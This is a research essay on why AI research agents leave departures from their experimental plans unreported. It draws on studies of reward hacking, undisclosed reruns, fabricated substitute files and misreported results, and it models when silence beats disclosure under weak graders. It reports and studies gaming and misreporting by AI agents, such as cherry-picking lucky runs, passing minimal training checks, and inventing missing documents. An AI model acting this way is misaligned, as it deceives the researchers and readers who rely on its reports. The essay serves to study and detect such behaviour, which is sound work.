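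| The task | A crash, timeout or slow run blocks the planned experiment, and a smaller one gets past the obstacle. | The agent expects a grader to mark down missing experiments, or its instructions lead it to write from the plan. |

Training can lead a model to leave deviations unreported without any intent to deceive. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same task. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), the model makes eight attempts, and training favours the behaviour in an attempt that scores above the average of the other seven.

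Suppose the planned experiment doesn't fit the budget, so all eight attempts shrink it. Five of the resulting papers disclose the change and score 0.4 each. The other three describe the planned experiment as if it had been run, and a grader who sees only the paper gives each of them 1. Each attempt that doesn't disclose the change then scores 1 − 4/7 ≈ 0.43 above the average of the other seven, while each attempt that does scores about 0.26 below. Training on these scores makes the agent less likely to disclose such changes.

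Training would reinforce the omission even if the agent had copied the method section from the plan by mistake in those three attempts, because the grader would see the same papers. An accidental omission, such as one caused by a lost plan, could therefore become a habit, and both explanations could be true of the same agent.

A task's instructions can also encourage an agent to leave deviations unreported. In their guidelines, Zhang and colleagues told their agents to base the paper on the research proposal, which the agents had written before the experiments, and to expand its method section instead of starting again. The guidelines also required every number to match the results files. An agent that followed both instructions literally after scaling down an experiment would describe the planned method but report numbers from the smaller run.

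However, the same guidelines told agents to carry out every planned step and to record any impossible ones in `SKIPPED.md`. They also warned that hiding limitations gets papers rejected. Although the agents had clear permission to disclose changes, about 38% of their papers contradicted their artifacts. A habit from training could explain this, but so could carelessness.

### When silence pays

A small model shows when a grader makes silence worthwhile. The numbers are invented. Suppose an agent has already cut its experiment and now writes the paper. If it stays silent and the grader doesn't notice, it earns 1, the same as for the full experiment. If the grader notices, which happens with probability d, it earns −k. If it discloses the cut, it earns r. The expected reward for silence is

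(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−k) = 1 − d(1 + k)

This is greater than r when

d < (1 − r) / (1 + k)

With r = 0.4 and no penalty beyond losing the reward (k = 0), the agent gets a higher expected reward by not reporting a cut, unless the grader catches more than 60% of unreported cuts. With a penalty as large as the reward (k = 1), the threshold falls to 30%. The table gives the threshold for other values of r and k.

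| Reward for a disclosed cut (r) | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A grader who sees only the paper can easily miss a silent cut. If such a grader catches 5% of silent cuts and r = 0.4, the penalty would have to exceed 11 times the reward before disclosure had a higher expected value.

A penalty that large would also punish honest agents. If the grader wrongly accused 5% of the agents that ran and reported the full experiment, the expected reward for an honest full run would be 1 − 0.05 × 12 = 0.4, no more than agents would earn by cutting the experiment and disclosing it.

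The grader could instead reward disclosure more generously. But with 5% detection and k = 0, r would have to be above 0.95, so an agent would gain almost nothing by running the full experiment. The grader could solve this by giving the higher reward only for unavoidable cuts, but it would need the logs to tell which cuts those were.

Poor detection also encourages agents to make cuts in the first place. Suppose the full experiment has probability p of finishing in time, and the agent gets no reward if it doesn't finish. If the agent would disclose a cut, cutting gives a higher expected reward only when p is below 0.4. If it can cut silently, with a 5% chance of detection and no penalty, its expected reward from cutting is 0.95, so cutting is better unless p is above 0.95.

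In this model, the agent doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training can favour whichever behaviour earns more reward. The model does assume that graders use the evidence they have, but one of Claude Code's papers in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that they don't always. The paper, on compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions), reported an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20.

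Three reviewing agents could open those files and were told to reject papers whose numbers didn't match the results. They gave the paper an average of 5.33 out of 10, below the acceptance threshold but above Claude Code's overall average of 4.6. Whether they missed the discrepancy or judged it minor, the false claim did little to lower the paper's score. Giving a grader access to the files raises d only if the grader checks the relevant ones and acts on what it finds.

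Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents inflate their claims when their experiments yield weak evidence. The compiler paper fits this suggestion, but we can't tell from the mismatch alone why the agent wrote 87.

### Gaming a score

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is getting a high score in a way the scorer did not intend. It is easier to measure than an unreported deviation because the researcher controls the score and knows which ways of getting it are legitimate.

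*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) measured it on 48 machine-learning tasks. In each, an agent received a published paper with its code, dataset and main result, and had to beat that result. The agents ran on two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with one H100 GPU. They had either four six-hour attempts or two 12-hour attempts.

The scoring gave agents little reason to accept an honest failure. The score was the percentage improvement over the published result, and an agent got zero if it didn't beat that result or if its submission broke the automatic rules against faked results. In the model, r and k were both 0, so the threshold was 1. An agent that couldn't beat the published result honestly had nothing to lose by gaming the score, however good the detection was.

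Moukpe and colleagues compared two harnesses. With the simpler one, Modular, the rate of gaming reached 47.9% in the worst configuration. They detected none with their own harness, ARG, which has the agent explore several solutions, back out of failed ones and analyse what went wrong.

Both harnesses used the same models, so a difference in training can't explain this contrast. One plausible explanation is that agents game the score when they can't make progress honestly, and that ARG gives them other ways to make progress. In the six-hour runs, GPT-5 succeeded in 33.9% of attempts with ARG and 9.4% with Modular.

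The results for Claude Sonnet 4 fit this less well. In the 12-hour runs it succeeded slightly less often with ARG (19.8%) than with Modular (22.9%), yet the auditors found no gaming with ARG. Something else about the harness may have mattered, or the audit may have missed gaming in ARG's solutions. Moukpe and colleagues did not estimate how often their audit missed gaming or flagged honest work, and they limit the result to the tasks, models and audit they used.

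These results are also limited evidence about unreported deviations, because the agents had a target to beat but no planned experiment to follow, and they submitted a solution instead of a paper. A high rate of gaming shows that an agent will sometimes take an illegitimate route to a score, but not how often the same agent would train on a tenth of the data and report using the full dataset.

The benchmark's checks on training would not catch such a cut either. Depending on the task, they required logs of at least 10 to 200 batches, a saved model of a minimum size and a small fall in the model's error. An epoch in the running example takes 500 batches, so an agent could stop less than halfway through the first epoch and still pass the batch check. The checks show whether any training happened, which helps against fabrication, but an agent rewarded for passing them would have no reason to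 finish a long run.

Infeasible tasks give more direct evidence about failures to report, because an honest agent can't complete them and has to say so. According to Siow and colleagues, Yang, Liu and Xu found undisclosed synthetic data in such a test, which is very close to an unreported deviation. But the test shows the effect of an obstacle and doesn't establish whether training made the models more likely to respond this way.

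### Whether scarce compute is the cause

If agents cut experiments mainly because they run out of memory or time, better hardware should reduce the number of cuts. Zhang and colleagues partly tested this by having one of their agents, Codex, repeat its work on more powerful hardware in all eight research areas that need a GPU. Codex again made three attempts per area, producing 24 papers on each kind of hardware. According to the results section, the new runs used eight 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs instead of the original single 48-gigabyte GPU, but the set-up description mentions only one H100.

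The papers' average score in artifact-aware review fell from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10 on the stronger hardware. Scores rose in three areas, stayed the same in one and fell in four. The largest drop was one point, in datasets and benchmarks, but each area had only three papers per kind of hardware. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the agent's ability to design experiments rather than compute.

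That is a reasonable conclusion about the quality of the papers, but the rerun provides little evidence about deviations, because Zhang and colleagues report only its review scores, not how often the new experiments departed from their plans. A paper can follow its plan exactly and still get a low score for a dull question or a missing baseline.

Codex was also a poor choice for testing whether compute causes deviations, because it had few of them. Only three of its 24 original papers in the GPU areas (12.5%) had a plan/execution mismatch. Even if the stronger hardware had prevented all three, the average review score might barely have changed. Testing Kimi Code, which had mismatches in eight of its 24 papers in those areas, would have been more informative.

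Agents had guidelines to fit the plan to their hardware and time limit, so a larger machine may also lead to a larger plan. An agent that underestimates running times by half will run out of time on any machine if it plans up to the limit. To isolate the effect of compute, a researcher would have to give the agent a fixed plan and vary only the hardware.

Other evidence suggests that scarcity is not the whole cause. The agents that Lee and colleagues audited often reduced the scope even when they had no deadline, and GLM-5.3 could have waited for its full-size filter runs. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi Code did not use its full compute budget. These agents acted as if time were short. Training on tasks with short time limits could produce that habit, but neither study examined how the models had been trained.

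Obstacles can trigger a deviation even if scarce compute isn't the underlying cause. Trehan and Chopra's agent simplified its experiments most often after timeouts, and the failed download in the PEGASUS reproduction had nothing to do with memory or speed. An agent in the habit of getting some result by any available route would respond the same way to all of these obstacles, and more compute would prevent only some of them.

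### Training an agent to be faithful to a method

A developer could also use rewards to discourage unreported changes. Falck and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday to replicate published experiments, and rewarded it partly for following the papers' methods. Faraday, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, directs a larger coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5. For each task, Faraday received a paper with one results figure removed. It had one hour on one-seventh of a GPU to regenerate the figure by running the experiment, and also had to write an account of what it did.

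Most of the original experiments were probably too large for that budget, so the instructions included rules for cuts. If the full experiment was infeasible, the agent was to run the most faithful smaller version and explain in its write-up how and why it had scaled down. It would lose credit for cutting an experiment that fitted the budget. In the model, these rules raise r for necessary cuts without making needless ones attractive.

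The judge, another copy of Codex, had ten minutes with the code, the full trajectory and the original figure, and could run the code again. It scored five things from 0 to 1:

- resemblance to the original figure
- support for the paper's claim
- fidelity of the implementation
- experimental effort
- scientific integrity

The reward was the average of five scores, so integrity counted for a fifth of it. An agent that scored zero for integrity would still earn a higher reward if misreporting raised its other four scores by more than 0.25 each on average. That would be difficult with a judge who reads the code, because skipping the real method should also lower the fidelity score. Faraday's instructions included a warning that fabrication would receive a score of zero.

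After training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the 242 training tasks and 60% of the 68 test tasks. Its advantage came from the figure, the claim and the depth of the experiments. On fidelity and integrity it only roughly matched Claude, even on the tasks it had trained on. Before training, the model was the weakest of those tested, so matching Claude may still be a considerable improvement. But the result doesn't show that rewarding fidelity produces an agent more faithful than the best existing ones.

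Individual runs show the kind of behaviour the reward was meant to encourage. One task was to train a network that learns precise timing. When training failed, Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's parameters by hand, which would have produced the right output without any learning. Faraday stopped it and found settings that made training work. Codex, working alone on the same task, steered the network towards the desired output and then picked a favourable saved version.

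In another task, on predicting the forces between atoms, Faraday repeated the experiment five times at each training-set size, while the best Codex run used one seed. Codex also presented its figure as a comparison of performance at two temperatures, although the code that generated the data had no temperature setting. This is a clear unreported deviation, because a reader of the figure would believe that a test took place when it didn't. Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the runs where Faraday's lead was largest, so they don't show how common such problems are.

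The judge also measures fidelity imperfectly. On ten tasks where it disagreed with a simpler judge, its rankings of the runs correlated only weakly with those of human experts, at 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts' rankings also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.30. A reward based on such a judge may partly train an agent to produce what the judge scores highly, even where that differs from fidelity.

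Falck and colleagues also tried to improve Codex through better instructions alone. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier runs and the judge's feedback and rewrote the prompt. The final version includes warnings against describing the paper's procedure when the code ran a different one, and against stopping early needlessly. According to the prompt, the rule about using the full hour was the most ignored, and agents submitted with more than 40 of their 60 minutes left.

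These descriptions are second-hand, since a model wrote them, but they suggest that Codex often stopped with plenty of time left. The rewritten prompt made no meaningful difference to its overall score. One would expect this if stopping early were a habit from training that instructions can't easily override. It would also fit the simpler explanation that the agent didn't know how to use the remaining time well.

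### The missing link to training

Most of this evidence concerns agents gaming a score, and very little of it connects an unreported change to a reward the agent received in training. Moukpe et al. and Zhang et al. tested already trained models, so they could vary the task but not the training. Their results are consistent with agents having learned in training to make work look finished, but also with agents reacting to obstacles in the task.

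Falck and colleagues trained a model, Faraday, but they rewarded fidelity throughout. They tested removing the coding agent and their method of crediting individual steps, but they did not test removing the criteria for fidelity and integrity. Faraday might have become just as faithful if the judge had scored only the figure and the claim. They suggest that judging whole runs afterwards may give agents fewer incentives for reward hacking than a fixed test would, but they leave open whether this holds at larger scale.

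Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same tasks. The judge would score one copy on the finished paper alone and the other on the paper, code and logs. Both copies would then get new experiments that don't fit the budget, and researchers would count how often each copy cut an experiment and how often it disclosed the cut. If the copy trained on papers alone disclosed fewer of its cuts, the difference in reward would be the cause. If the copies differed in disclosure but cut experiments equally often, the difference in reward would explain why cuts went unreported but not why the agent made them.

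## Honesty failures, and how to tell the three explanations apart

An agent that trained a model on 5,000 pictures might report 50,000 because it lost the plan or because of a habit learned in its own training. Calling the report dishonest makes a further claim about what the agent knew when it wrote the paper.

### What makes a false report dishonest

An honesty failure occurs when both of these hold at the time the agent writes its report:

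1. The agent represents that it departed from the plan. This means it has that information in a form it can use, for example to answer a question or choose its next step.
2. It reports that it kept to the plan, or leaves out the departure even though it also represents that the reader needs to know.

The definition of an honesty failure requires neither consciousness nor a wish to deceive. Suppose an agent falsely writes "three seeds" because complete-looking papers scored well in training. This is an honesty failure if the agent has the true number available and internally represents that readers will rely on the false one.

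In a long project, an agent may know in the third hour that it dropped two seeds but no longer know in the twelfth, because the harness has replaced the early session with a summary. If it then writes "three seeds", it doesn't know that the report is false. If a coding agent doesn't tell the agent writing the paper about a change, the writing agent makes an honest mistake, though the coding agent may have been dishonest towards the agent it reports to.

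A careless agent also doesn't know that its statement is false, but it could easily have found out, for example by opening the configuration file. Human researchers make many such mistakes. *Beyond fabrication* cites a finding that statcheck, a program that recomputes the p-values in psychology papers, found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it examined. The paper describes such errors as mostly inadvertent.

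Carelessness becomes dishonesty when an agent claims to have done a check that it knows it didn't do. If it writes "we verified that every run used three seeds" without opening a log, the sentence is false even if every run did use three seeds. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in half of their papers. These may include cases like this, but an agent can also make such a claim innocently because of a faulty checker.

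The kind of error in a paper is weak evidence of what the agent knew. For *Beyond fabrication*, human annotators checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers from *Into the Unknown*. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The study treats fabrication as a question of intent and misattribution as one of record-keeping.

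An honest mistake is a sensible first guess for a misattributed number, because it is easy to copy from the wrong row, but an agent can also knowingly present the score of a short trial as the score of the full run. A number that appears in none of the files may be invented, or it may come from a calculation that the agent ran and never saved. The four-in-five figure makes wholesale invention look less common, but it doesn't measure honesty.

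### What can show that a model knew

Investigators have to infer an agent's knowledge from its trajectory. The weakest evidence is that the information was in the context window, for example in an error message. Models overlook details in long contexts, so its presence there shows only that the agent could have known.

An action that makes sense only if the agent registered the information is better evidence. Suppose a download fails, and the agent writes its own document and saves it under the missing file's name. This is hard to explain unless the agent had registered that the file was missing.

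Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes mention the departure there. This reasoning is useful but imperfect evidence. *Beyond fabrication* cites studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which found that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. An agent can therefore act on information it never mentions, so the lack of an admission doesn't prove that it was unaware of the departure.

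An agent's stated reasoning is more reliable evidence of what it knew than of why it acted. If an agent writes "only one seed finished, so I'll keep the table simple", it probably knew that only one seed had finished, but the wish for a simple table may have had nothing to do with its choice. An investigator should still check the statement against the logs, because agents make mistakes about their own work. Claude-Opus-4.8, for example, once recorded a departure from its plan that had never happened.

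Errors that all make the agent's method look better don't show that the agent knew its numbers were wrong. If ten misreported numbers all favor the method, chance is a poor explanation, since ten tosses of a fair coin all come up heads only about once in 1,000 attempts. But an agent that looks for bugs only when a result is disappointing will also end up with mostly favorable errors, possibly without realizing it.

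### Undisclosed reruns in InnovationEval

In machine-learning research, the most direct evidence of knowledge comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude-Fable-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The technique had to be new and beat a strong baseline, and the agents had no internet access.

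Epoch compared the agents' results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6-Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope. Claude-Fable-5's technique produced no improvement.

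Both agents reported better results than these. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, and the best of 20 about 1.9.

According to *Beyond fabrication*, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, which inflates the average more than choosing a single best run does. With four datasets and ten runs, picking the best score on each dataset raises the average by 1.5 points, while picking the run with the best average raises it by about 0.8 if chance affects each dataset independently. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many runs the agent made and how it chose among them.

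Owen and Bye report that the transcripts show both agents recognising that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Claude-Fable-5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some metrics. GPT-5.6-Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all.

The assignment was to find a better technique, and picking lucky runs isn't one, so Owen and Bye exclude the resulting gains as out of scope. If the assignment counts as the plan, the reruns are a material deviation that GPT-5.6-Sol did not report.

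The transcripts show what the agents recognised when they made the reruns, but an honesty failure depends on what they knew when they wrote their reports. The evidence is stronger against Claude-Fable-5, even though it disclosed more, because its write-up mentions some of the reruns and so it can't have forgotten the practice altogether. GPT-5.6-Sol mentioned none of its reruns, which is worse for readers, but it may have lost the information by the time it wrote.

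Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherence. The definition of an honesty failure doesn't require intent, so Claude-Fable-5's behaviour probably meets it. The main doubt is whether the agent noticed, while writing, that readers needed the same information for the other metrics. The evidence covers only two agents on one task, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

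Epoch also gave the task to a newer model, GPT-6-Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. It achieved the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but did not mention SDPO or acknowledge that it drew on existing work. During the project it had searched the starting code for "SDPO", which is good evidence that it knew the technique by name.

The assignment asked for a new method, so readers needed to know where it came from. GPT-6-Astra had the best integrity record in *Into the Unknown*, where the judge compared each paper with its code and logs. That comparison is good at catching a misreported number of seeds, but an agent can write a paper that matches its files and still hide the source of its idea.

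### Broken tools and missing files

A larger study measured failures to report, using much simpler tasks. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 short assignments in fields such as medicine and economics. They designed each assignment so that the agent couldn't do what the user asked and only had to say so to be honest.

| Obstacle | What counted as a failure to report | Average rate | Range across models |
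|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | The agent answered without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the needed information | The agent gave a definite answer anyway | 76% | 55% to 90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similarly named one was beside it | The agent answered from the other file without saying so | 54% | 2.5% to 90% |
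| There was no tool for downloading the file | The agent didn't report the failed download | 72% | 30% to 97.5% |
| The file to be downloaded didn't exist | The agent didn't report the failed download | 61% | 0% to 82.5% |

These rates were not measured on research agents, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But similar obstacles come up in machine-learning experiments. An agent that answers from a similarly named file without saying so does much the same thing as one that can't load the planned dataset and trains on another without reporting the change.

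Digital Trends, a technology news site, appears to describe the same study in its account of a Reuters investigation into misbehaving agents, though it doesn't name the paper. It reports the researchers' view that this behaviour isn't hallucination, because the agents knew the task had gone wrong. The evidence for that claim is narrower than the table suggests.

Guo and colleagues do not require knowledge in their definition of deception. They score success as 1 and failure as 0, and count a case as deceptive when

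Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report, τ is the trajectory, and Φ is the score. A report is deceptive under this definition whenever it makes a failed task look successful, so an agent that honestly misread a file could meet it. The judge, GPT-5, saw only the instructions, the document and the agent's final answer, so the rates measure how often agents stayed silent, not what they knew.

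The evidence that agents knew their answers were unsupported comes from ten trajectories that Guo and colleagues selected as representative. In one, an agent looking for the dose of a drug logged "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Ten selected examples can't show how many of the other agents also knew.

The task design fills part of this gap. The tasks were short, so an agent that encountered a broken tool saw the error message shortly before answering and is unlikely to have forgotten it. Ignorance is more plausible where the file was readable but irrelevant, because an agent could mistake a nearby figure for the one it needed. That may be one reason this obstacle had the highest rate.

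An invented file is the strongest evidence that an agent knew its report was false. Agents fabricated the document they had failed to download in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and in 45% of the tasks where the document didn't exist. The judge counted an agent as honest if its answer or the invented file contained any hint that the content was synthetic. These rates are a better indication of how often agents knowingly misreport than the higher rates in the table.

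GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but it consistently labelled the file as synthetic, so the substitution wasn't misleading. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained GPT-5 against deception, as described in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. If so, the training worked only in some situations. GPT-5 reported every missing document, but it did not report a failed download in 72.5% of the tasks where it had no download tool.

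Three further experiments changed the instructions. One removed the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice option, and another removed the task that was supposed to follow the download. The third told agents not to guess or simulate, and to report anything unusual. The table shows how often agents failed to report before and after each change.

| Model | No fixed format | No follow-up task | Told to report problems |
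|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5% → 47.5% | 90% → 70% | 63.8% → 25% |
| Kimi-K2 | 95% → 72.5% | 90% → 76.3% | 83.3% → 50% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% → 52.5% | 62.5% → 60% | 77.5% → 30% |

The effect of the follow-up task is the least certain. Kimi-K2's starting rate of 90% doesn't match the study's main results, which imply 77.5%. If it started at 77.5%, its rate hardly fell. Removing the follow-up task also didn't reduce the share of invented files for any of the three models.

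Agents may leave some problems unreported because they are following the user's required format. An agent that must answer A, B, C or D has no obvious place to write that it couldn't open the file. A research agent faces a similar constraint when a checklist allows only "pass" or "fail".

Telling agents to report problems removed between 40% and 61% of the failures, which is hard to explain if the agents hadn't noticed the problems. But the same instruction told them not to guess, and an agent that doesn't guess has less to disclose. The instruction may also have made them check more carefully. The result is evidence against ignorance as the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that the remaining omissions were dishonest.

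### How the explanations combine

Reward pressure is compatible with either a lost plan or dishonesty, because it explains how the behaviour arose, while the other two are competing explanations of what the agent knew when it wrote the report. Training can teach an agent to copy its method section from the plan without checking the runs, so it doesn't know the runs deviated. Training can also teach an agent to leave out a cut to the experiment that it remembers making.

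Dishonesty can explain why an agent did not report a change to the experimental plan, but not why it made the change. An agent makes no claim to anyone by entering one seed in a configuration file, so it can be honest or dishonest only when it describes the experiment to someone else.

A readiness to misreport doesn't by itself explain why an agent cuts an experiment. The agent also needs a reason to want a smaller experiment, such as saving time or getting past an error. Expecting to hide the cut can still contribute to the decision because, in the incentive model, a cut is worth more to an agent that can keep quiet about it.

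The explanations can also apply in sequence within a single project. An agent might forget to run a planned baseline, notice the omission while writing the paper, and not disclose it because incomplete papers scored badly in training. Forgetting the plan explains why the baseline is missing, but knowingly failing to disclose the omission is dishonest. Training explains why the agent was disposed to be dishonest at that point.

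Digital Trends describes another experiment in which rewards may have increased false claims. Agents running on Chinese models competed for customer contracts and made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions. After the agents had learned from earlier rounds, the rate of deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. US models did no better. This fits the idea that agents can learn dishonesty from competition, but the article doesn't explain how the agents learned, and a sales pitch gives an agent a more obvious motive to exaggerate than a methods section does.

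### Five tests

Each explanation predicts a different response when researchers change what the agent knows, how it is rewarded or how hard the work is. The table assumes that the agent has already departed from the plan, except in the last row. It also assumes that an agent under reward pressure knows about the departure.

| Test | Prediction if the agent lost track of the plan | Prediction if rewards keep it silent | Prediction if it knowingly misreports |
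|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the plan, beside the configuration, just before the write-up | Many more departures disclosed | Little change | Little change |
| Give a disclosed cut as much credit as the full experiment | Little change | Many more departures disclosed | More disclosed if the agent was after the credit, otherwise little change |
| Ask the same agent to list its departures, without opening any files | The list omits them | The list includes them if an admission costs nothing | The list includes them, or the agent denies what its trajectory shows it knew |
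| Ask a fresh agent that has the plan and logs to list the departures | It finds some that the first agent can't list | It finds ones that the first agent can also list | It finds ones that the first agent can list or falsely denies |
| Make the same plan harder to carry out | Cuts depend on the length of the session more than on difficulty | More cuts, with disclosure depending on what it earns | No prediction about cuts, but the agent hides the ones it makes |

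The last two columns are similar because an agent that leaves out a known deviation in response to rewards is also knowingly misreporting. The tests can show that an agent knew about the deviation and, separately, that changing the reward changes what it reports. When reward pressure and dishonesty are both present, the tests can't rule out either one.

An agent that is reminded only of the plan may copy the planned number of seeds into the paper, when it would otherwise have taken the correct number from the configuration file. The plan therefore has to appear next to the configuration, so that the agent can see the difference. This also hints that someone may compare the two, which could make even an agent that was knowingly withholding the deviation disclose more.

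Asking an agent to list its departures can also mislead, because the question invites guesses. Researchers should put the same question to agents that kept to their plans. Suppose 80% of agents that dropped two seeds list this as a departure, but so do 15% of agents that ran all three. If agents that don't know guess at the same 15% rate, the share of the first group that really knew is

(0.80 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 76%

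Researchers wouldn't need to repeat the experiments for most of these tests. They could save the agent's session just before the write-up and resume it several times, once unchanged, once with the plan restated and once with full credit offered for disclosing deviations. Every copy would contain the same deviation, so any difference between the papers would concern only how the agent reported it.

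### What researchers have already tried

Nobody seems to have tested whether restating the plan to a research agent just before the write-up affects disclosure. Kirgis and colleagues came closest in a run where they had GPT-5.6-Sol reread its instructions on every turn, but their earlier runs had shown no misreporting for this to prevent.

Rewarding disclosure has been only partly tested. Faraday's training rewarded integrity but had no comparison model, and Guo and colleagues asked agents for disclosure without rewarding it. Their result shows that agents can disclose much more than they do by default, so it is worth testing a reward for disclosure against a comparison model.

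None of these studies compared an agent's own list of departures from the plan with those it left out of its paper. Developers can train a model to report on itself, but its answers would then reflect that training as well as what the model knew.

Giving the logs to a fresh agent is the test researchers have run most often, though usually for another purpose. The judge in *Into the Unknown* and the artifact-aware reviewers of Zhang and colleagues both read the files behind a paper. Their results show that many departures are visible in the record, but without a matching list from the original agent, they can't show whether that agent knew about them.

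Several studies have made tasks harder or impossible. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues (mentioned by Guo and colleagues), gives agents coding tasks whose written requirements contradict the tests, so agents can pass only by violating the requirements. Such tasks show what agents do when they can't succeed honestly. To separate the explanations, researchers would also need easier versions of the same task, a fixed plan, and separate counts of how often agents cut something from the plan and how often they disclose it.

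### Three cases

In the kernel study, Claude-Fable-5 built its checker from the launcher instead of the plan, so the checker reported that all runs were complete when four were missing. Nothing in the auditors' account suggests that the agent knew about the missing runs. If a researcher had placed the plan beside the launcher before the write-up, the agent would probably have noticed them. Extra credit for disclosure would have made no difference. If asked to list its departures from the plan from memory, the agent would probably have left these runs out. The auditors found them by reading the record, and a fresh agent could have done the same. The most likely explanation is that the agent checked carelessly and then made a false report without knowing it was false.

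In WM-1, the coding agent's log records the switch away from the tree search, so the agent knew about the change and disclosed it there. The most informative test would have been to give the agent a planner that ran at a reasonable speed. If the agent had then kept the tree search, the slow planner would explain the switch. The project never reached a paper, so nobody can say whether the agent would have been honest with readers.

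For the InnovationEval reruns, the transcripts already show that both agents understood the practice when they used it, so reminding them of the assignment should have little effect unless GPT-5.6-Sol had forgotten the reruns by the time it wrote. Asking it to list its reruns at that point, before it could reopen any files, would show whether it had forgotten. If it had not, resuming the same session with full credit for an honest negative result would show whether it had left the reruns out for the sake of the score.

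## Reporting rules that would bring deviations into the open

Medical researchers and psychologists also depart from their plans, and both fields have rules requiring authors to report when they do. These rules are a good starting point for research agents. But researchers have measured how often authors break them, and the results are a reason not to rely on a rule that nobody enforces.

### What human researchers have to report

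A researcher who preregisters a study writes down its hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, and deposits this plan in a public registry that records the date. Clinical trials had such registries long before psychology did, because a trial often measures many outcomes, such as pain, blood pressure and days in hospital, and any of them can improve by chance. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 14 independent outcomes that each have a 5% chance of showing a false improvement. The chance that at least one does is

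1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

If researchers can choose their main outcome after seeing the results, a useless drug has about an even chance of looking effective. Naming one main outcome in advance lowers that chance to 5%, provided the paper reports that outcome.

The 2025 version of CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, allows important changes after a trial has begun, but says authors should report them and give the reasons. These changes include any outcomes or analyses that weren't specified in advance.

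Willroth and Atherton's *Best Laid Plans* (2024) offers psychologists a more detailed format for reporting departures from a preregistered plan. For each departure, authors give the original wording, what they did instead, the reason, when they decided on the change, and how it might affect a reader's interpretation. The timing matters because researchers who change an analysis before seeing any data can't have picked the change for its result.

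Some published papers contain similar statements. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, a psychology paper, lists two minor departures from its plan in its transparency statement. The authors corrected a structural error in the planned statistical model, and they used a Bayesian model where the plan specified a frequentist one. A reader can compare the plan with the final analysis without opening the registry.

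### How often authors break the rules

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial. It used an older version of CONSORT, which already required authors to report changed outcomes, and counted any declared change as correct reporting.

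All five journals endorsed CONSORT, but 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke it. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes. Authors declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter. Another journal suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it leaves the main results unaffected, but readers can't judge that unless they know about the switch. Enforcement was also slow, since each trial took one to seven hours to check and only 29 had a public protocol.

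Psychologists did no better in the early years of preregistration. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 studies from papers that carried a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. Two studies followed their plans, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) left at least one departure undisclosed or only partly disclosed, although their authors had filled in a form with space to report departures.

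These figures may be too low, because Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague. They also excluded 11 of the 38 plans because they couldn't identify the final version or the plan lacked basic details.

Authors fully disclosed a changed sample size in six of 11 studies, but changed exclusion criteria in only five of 17 and a changed analysis in only five of 18. This is likely because a sample size is a single number, which authors can easily compare with the plan. Seven studies had a larger sample than planned and two had a smaller one, whereas research agents that change the sample size nearly always make it smaller.

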